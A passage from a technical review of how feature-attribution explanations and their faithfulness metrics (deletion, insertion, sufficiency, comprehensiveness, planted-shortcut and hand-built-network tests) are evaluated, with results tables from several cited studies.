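| Context Length Probing | 0.332 | 0.320 | 0.483 | 0.453 |
| ReAGent | 0.358 | 0.319 | 0.505 | 0.439 |
| Sentence removal | 0.341 | 0.307 | 0.526 | 0.458 |

The graph improved every result, but the best method to use with it depends on the metric. Of the three methods, sentence removal has the best deletion AUC and the worst MAS.

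CAGE did better in all 80 of the main comparisons, with average improvements of 11% on two datasets and 16% on a third. These amount to only 40 separate comparisons, because the deletion and MAS results come from the same removals. Some margins were tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185. The tests cover only highest-first removal and include no random control. CAGE sets negative scores to zero to keep the credit stable as it passes through the graph, so its scores don't distinguish a sentence that counted against the answer from one that had no effect.

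Chen, Plaat and van Stein (*Every Component Is a Lookup*, 2026) use both removal orders and a random control to test UNPACK, their method for tracing a prediction back through a language model's components to the input tokens. In May 2026 they tested it on 300 sentences with GPT-2 small. They set the tokens' internal representations to zero in each order and measured the area between the two probability curves.

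| Attribution | Area between the curves (higher is better) | Sentences with a positive area |
|---|---|---|
| UNPACK | 0.085 | 100% |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.084 | 99% |
| AttnLRP | 0.066 | 99% |
| CP-LRP | 0.049 | 91% |
| Random ranking | −0.001 | 49% |

The random ranking scored almost exactly zero, as expected when both curves use the same replacement, and all four methods clearly beat it. The top two methods' scores are too close to tell which is better.

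Information Flow Routes nearly tied for first place, even though its scores are all positive and don't depend on which next word the tester wants to explain. The test therefore gives little indication of whether an attribution explains why the model predicted one word rather than another.

A further experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how much this can matter. They measured how much credit a name in the prompt received for predicting itself and for predicting a different name. AttnLRP gave the name 54.5% of the total positive credit in the first case and −4.3% in the second. Information Flow Routes gave it 7.2% in both, yet the area between the curves had ranked this method above AttnLRP.

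## Can tests with known answers show which metric to trust?

Chen and colleagues needed to know part of the right answer to see that the area between the curves had overrated one method. Usually nobody knows even that much. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues describe this as a paradox in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*. Judging an explanation requires precise knowledge of how the model behaves, but people want explanations because they lack that knowledge.

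If sufficiency and comprehensiveness rank two attributions in opposite orders, we can't tell which ranking is right without knowing the true attribution. Some researchers have therefore built datasets and networks for which they know the true attribution in advance. Others have looked for checks that don't require a known answer, such as whether a metric gives a random attribution a poor score.

### Planting the evidence

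*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) describes a procedure for text classifiers. It plants a shortcut, a simple rule that gives away the label, and checks whether attributions find it.

1. Choose tokens that never occur in the dataset and a rule that links them to the label.
2. Copy some of the real texts, insert the tokens at random positions, and label the copies according to the rule. The copies make the dataset 20% larger.
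3. Train one model on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
4. Test both models on new texts that all contain the shortcut.
5. Compute attributions for the model trained on the enlarged dataset and see how highly they rank the planted tokens.

In step 4, models trained with the shortcut were right at least 99.7% of the time, and models trained without it were right 50% of the time. The planted tokens must therefore have determined the answers. Precision is the share of the planted tokens that an attribution places at the top of its ranking. These are the results for long film reviews with BERT and with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word:

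| Model and attribution | One token gives the label | Token counts only if a partner is present | Order of two tokens gives the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient size | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| BERT, gradient × input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| LSTM, gradient size | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| LSTM, gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |

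Gradient size is the best of the three for BERT but not for the LSTM, so even a known answer for one trained network is weak evidence about another. An attribution that always finds one of two tokens but misses the other would get a precision of 0.5. As shown earlier, deletion can fail to detect that omission.

These results compare attribution methods, not removal metrics, but they could also be used to evaluate the metrics. For example, a suppression test that scored gradient × input above gradient size for these BERT models would have ranked the two methods in the wrong order.

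A network may ignore a watermark planted in a photograph because the rest of the picture already contains plenty of evidence about the label. Zhou and colleagues removed that evidence by assigning new labels by coin toss to photographs of two similar bird species. They then altered every image with a positive label, for example by blurring part of it or adding a watermark. Any model that does clearly better than chance must be using the alteration.

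Of 100 models trained this way, 70 reached an accuracy above 95%. Nearly all of the attribution should then lie in the region that the alteration can affect. This also applies to unaltered images, because a missing watermark is evidence too. None of the five attribution methods did this consistently. SHAP did best. When the region covered 40% of the image, SHAP placed 69% of its attribution there on average, compared with the 40% expected from a random map.

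Attention did worse. In beer reviews with random labels, Zhou and colleagues changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" if the label was positive and to "a" if it was negative. The classifier was right over 97% of the time, which it could achieve only by using these articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the text but received only 8.6% of the attention.

### Setting the weights by hand

A trained network may still use only part of the planted evidence. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with informative objects both in the centre and near the edge. It classified every training image correctly using only the objects near the edge. An attribution that ignored the centre would have been right about the network but scored as wrong against the dataset's known answers.

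They therefore set a network's weights by hand. It receives an image with patches of several colours on a plain background and names the patch colour that covers the most pixels. To recognise a colour value N, it uses ReLU units, which output z if z is positive and 0 otherwise:

I(x > i) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

I(x = N) = ReLU(I(x > N − 1) − I(x > N))

For whole numbers, I(x > i) is 1 when x exceeds i and 0 otherwise, so I(x = N) is 1 only when x equals N. For each colour, the network counts the pixels whose red, green and blue values all match. Every pixel of the winning colour therefore supports the answer equally, every pixel of another patch colour counts against it, and the background has no effect.

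Zhang and colleagues ranked attribution methods by how well they recovered the pixels that supported the answer, then compared this ranking with those from removal metrics. They also built a version of the network that reacts erratically to colours it wasn't designed for, as a trained network might to unfamiliar input. The table shows each metric's rank correlation with the known answer.

| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-n |
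|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores unfamiliar colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Reacts erratically to them | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

This is the most direct evidence here on whether removal metrics can be trusted. Insertion, which is a suppression test averaged over every keep budget, does worst. With the erratic network, its ranking had practically no relation to the truth, as one would expect from the earlier argument about disruptive replacements.

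Insertion did only moderately well even with the better-behaved network, possibly because the winning colour's pixels are redundant. If the network converts its counts to probabilities with a softmax, as is usual, and there are five patch colours, seven pixels of the winning colour on a plain background are enough to give a probability of 0.996. An attribution can then get a nearly perfect insertion score by ranking only a handful of the right pixels at the top, even though the answer key contains all of them. The correlations are also rough, because they come from a small number of attribution methods.

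The choice of replacement mattered for the attributions too. Integrated gradients passed Zhang and colleagues' test when it started from the true background colour, a very dark grey with red, green and blue values of 20, and failed when it started from black. For a trained network, no background colour is known to be neutral.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one. In their view, a method that fails on a simple network can't be reliable for all networks, but one that passes may still fail elsewhere. The same applies to metrics. Insertion's poor result shows that it can mislead, but the 0.81 for sensitivity-n doesn't show that it would work on a language model.

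### Cutting regions off from the output

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, kept the trained weights but changed how the network was connected. They arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid, passed each through the network separately, and gave each its own output. The output for the top-left photograph can't depend on the other three, so any attribution to them is a mistake. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the correct photograph, so attribution spread evenly over the grid scores 0.25.

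The bottom-right photograph showed the same class as the top-left one. Grad-CAM highlighted both, although only one could affect the output. Methods that use input gradients were almost perfect, as expected, since the gradient for a disconnected pixel is exactly zero.

Rao and colleagues compared attribution methods, not removal metrics, but we can infer from their setup how a suppression test would behave. If a tester keeps the half of the grid that Grad-CAM highlights, everything removed is disconnected from the output, so the output doesn't change. Grad-CAM gets a perfect result even though half of the kept area is irrelevant. The tester could expose this mistake by keeping only a quarter of the grid.

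The wiring shows only which photographs can't affect the output. A map that covered the correct photograph evenly would get a perfect score without identifying which parts of that photograph the network used.

### How often does a metric beat a coin toss?

The remaining tests of metrics do without a full answer key. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, define a metric's diagnosticity as

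D = P(the metric scores u above v, given that u is more faithful than v)

where u and v are two attributions for the same input. Since nobody knows which is more faithful, they take u from an established attribution method and make v random. If the chance that v is really the better one is at most ε, they prove that the resulting estimate is within ε of the true diagnosticity.

Chan and colleagues drew 8,000 pairs of one real and one random attribution for each combination of three datasets and two classifiers. For BERT, comprehensiveness scored the real attribution higher in 76.7% of pairs on average, and sufficiency did so in 73.6%. For a convolutional network, the averages were 75.5% and 75.1%. A metric that checks only whether removing the top word changes the predicted label scored the real attribution higher in 8.1% of pairs for BERT and 10.5% for the convolutional network, because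 the label rarely changes and most pairs tie. They recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which need at most five runs of the model per text.

Zhao and Aletras applied the same idea to normalised versions of the metrics, using other datasets and attribution methods, and both metrics did worse than chance. They also found that diagnosticity varied more between tasks than between attribution methods, so a tester can't assume that a diagnosticity score from one setting applies to another.

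The proof also depends on ε being small, and nobody has measured ε. In the ICE experiments, gradients often did worse than random selections, which suggests that ε may not be small. If random attributions were really better in 20% of pairs, a perfect metric would have a measured diagnosticity of 80%, and a metric that shared the attribution methods' mistakes could score higher. Two of Chan and colleagues' six attribution variants, LIME and a method that omits one word at a time, also query the model on texts with missing words. Removal metrics may favour them partly for that reason.

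*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) replaces the random attributions with a causal intervention and extends the idea to written explanations. Suppose a model answers "No" to "Is Rihanna a researcher?" because it has stored the fact that she is a singer. An explanation that gives her a different occupation is then unfaithful. An evaluator can edit the stored fact so that one explanation is true of the model and another is false, then check which one the metric scores higher. This gives better grounds for calling one explanation more faithful, provided the edit changes the stored fact and little else.

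### Reliable is not the same as valid

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, argue that without known answers nobody can check whether a metric is valid, meaning that it really measures faithfulness. But researchers can check whether it is reliable. Their framework, MetaQuantus, changes the image or the network's weights and averages four results, each between 0 and 1:

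- how similar the scores remain after small changes that leave the predicted class the same
- how often each attribution method keeps its rank after those small changes
- how different the scores become after disruptive changes that alter the predicted class
- how often the scores get worse after those disruptive changes

On ImageNet, highest-first removal averaged 0.70, while faithfulness correlation, which resembles sensitivity-n, averaged 0.48. After small changes, attribution methods kept their ranks about 71% of the time with highest-first removal and 34% with faithfulness correlation. With only three methods, random shuffling would preserve a third of the ranks on average, so the rankings from faithfulness correlation on single images were close to arbitrary.

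That seems to contradict the good result for sensitivity-n in AttributionLab. Both results could hold if such a metric is noisy on each image but roughly right on average. It could then compare methods over a dataset but not judge a single explanation.

The disruptive half of the test is harder to justify. MetaQuantus scrambles the network's weights, recomputes the explanation for the scrambled network, and counts a worse score in the metric's favour. But the new explanation could be perfectly faithful to the scrambled network, even though that network no longer works. A removal metric's score might get worse only because the scrambled network's confidence behaves differently, and the metric would still get credit.

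### The metric that passed every check

In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) tested metrics with two maps that ignore the network: random noise and an edge detector, which Tomsett and colleagues had also used. They compared these maps with 14 attribution methods on 15 combinations of dataset and network. They expected the random map to rank last and the edge detector second to last.

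| Metric | Edge detector second to last | Random map last |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Insertion into a black image | 4 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Insertion into a blurred image | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Their proposed metric | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

The failures of deletion are serious. On average, the random map's deletion AUC was 0.302, slightly better than Grad-CAM's 0.310.

The proposed metric is an insertion test with an adversarial replacement. It makes every pixel one brightness level (out of 255) lighter or darker, whichever increases the network's error. It then restores the original pixels in order of attribution and measures the area under the probability curve. The altered image looks the same as the original to a person, so the network never receives a picture with large blank areas.

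However, like the adversarial replacement that Hsieh and colleagues used, it is designed in a way that almost guarantees it will favour rankings by gradient size. On all three datasets, the top two methods were plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad averaged 0.562 and plain gradients averaged 0.544, and no other method exceeded 0.496.

A metric that passes the checks can detect two kinds of worthless map, but it may still rank the real methods incorrectly. A change of one brightness level is also weak evidence of what would happen if an object disappeared from the picture.

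### Attributions to features the model never learned to use

An attribution method can also pass a planted-evidence test because the planted feature is easy to see. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict the label. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it gave no information about the label. In the third, no training image had a watermark.

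The networks trained with an informative watermark relied on it, as their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative. Clark and colleagues then used five attribution methods to measure the average attribution inside the watermarked area relative to the whole image.

The ratio was around 2 when a test image had a watermark and around 1 when it didn't, regardless of how the network was trained. Depending on the method, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, while whether the watermark had been a useful clue during training explained only 2% to 3%. An edge detector produced a similar pattern. A researcher who tested only the networks that relied on the watermark would have concluded that all five methods worked.

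When Clark and colleagues reversed the colour encoding, so that dark pixels had high values, Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP gave the watermark less attribution than they gave the same area without it. The retrained networks were as accurate as before. These methods probably measure importance relative to zero, which is black in one encoding and white in the other.

A lightness experiment with animals and vehicles gave similar results. Every method except one gave brighter images more attribution for lightness, whether or not lightness had been a clue in training. Zhou and colleagues had found a related pattern for SHAP, which gave more attribution to watermarks in larger type.

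High attribution to an unfamiliar watermark isn't necessarily unfaithful. Networks trained without watermarks had an AUROC of 0.90 on clean images and 0.87 when half of the images had a watermark, so the watermark did affect their output somewhat. Clark and colleagues measured whether attributions follow what is informative about the label, which is not the same as what changes the output. More damagingly, the ratio barely differed between networks that relied on the watermark as a clue and networks for which it was uninformative. Planted-evidence tests therefore need a control network that never learned the shortcut, and a method should get credit only for the extra attribution in the network that did learn it.

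A network can use even an uninformative watermark as a suppressor variable, to cancel noise in another input. Suppose input 1 is a signal plus noise, input 2 is the noise alone, and the model computes input 1 − input 2. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 2, the inputs are 3 and 2 and the output is 1. Replacing input 2 with 0 changes the output from 1 to 3, even though input 2 has no information about the signal. A suppression test therefore penalises an attribution that ranks input 2 as unimportant.

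Clark and colleagues cite earlier work showing that removal metrics give higher scores to explanations that credit suppressor variables, and conclude that these metrics are unsuitable for judging whether explanations can detect shortcuts. But if the goal is to learn what the model did, the higher score is correct, because the model does use input 2. The risk is that people misread the explanation. A model that predicts reoffending might use race only to cancel its influence on other inputs, and a faithful attribution that marks race as important could look like proof of discrimination.
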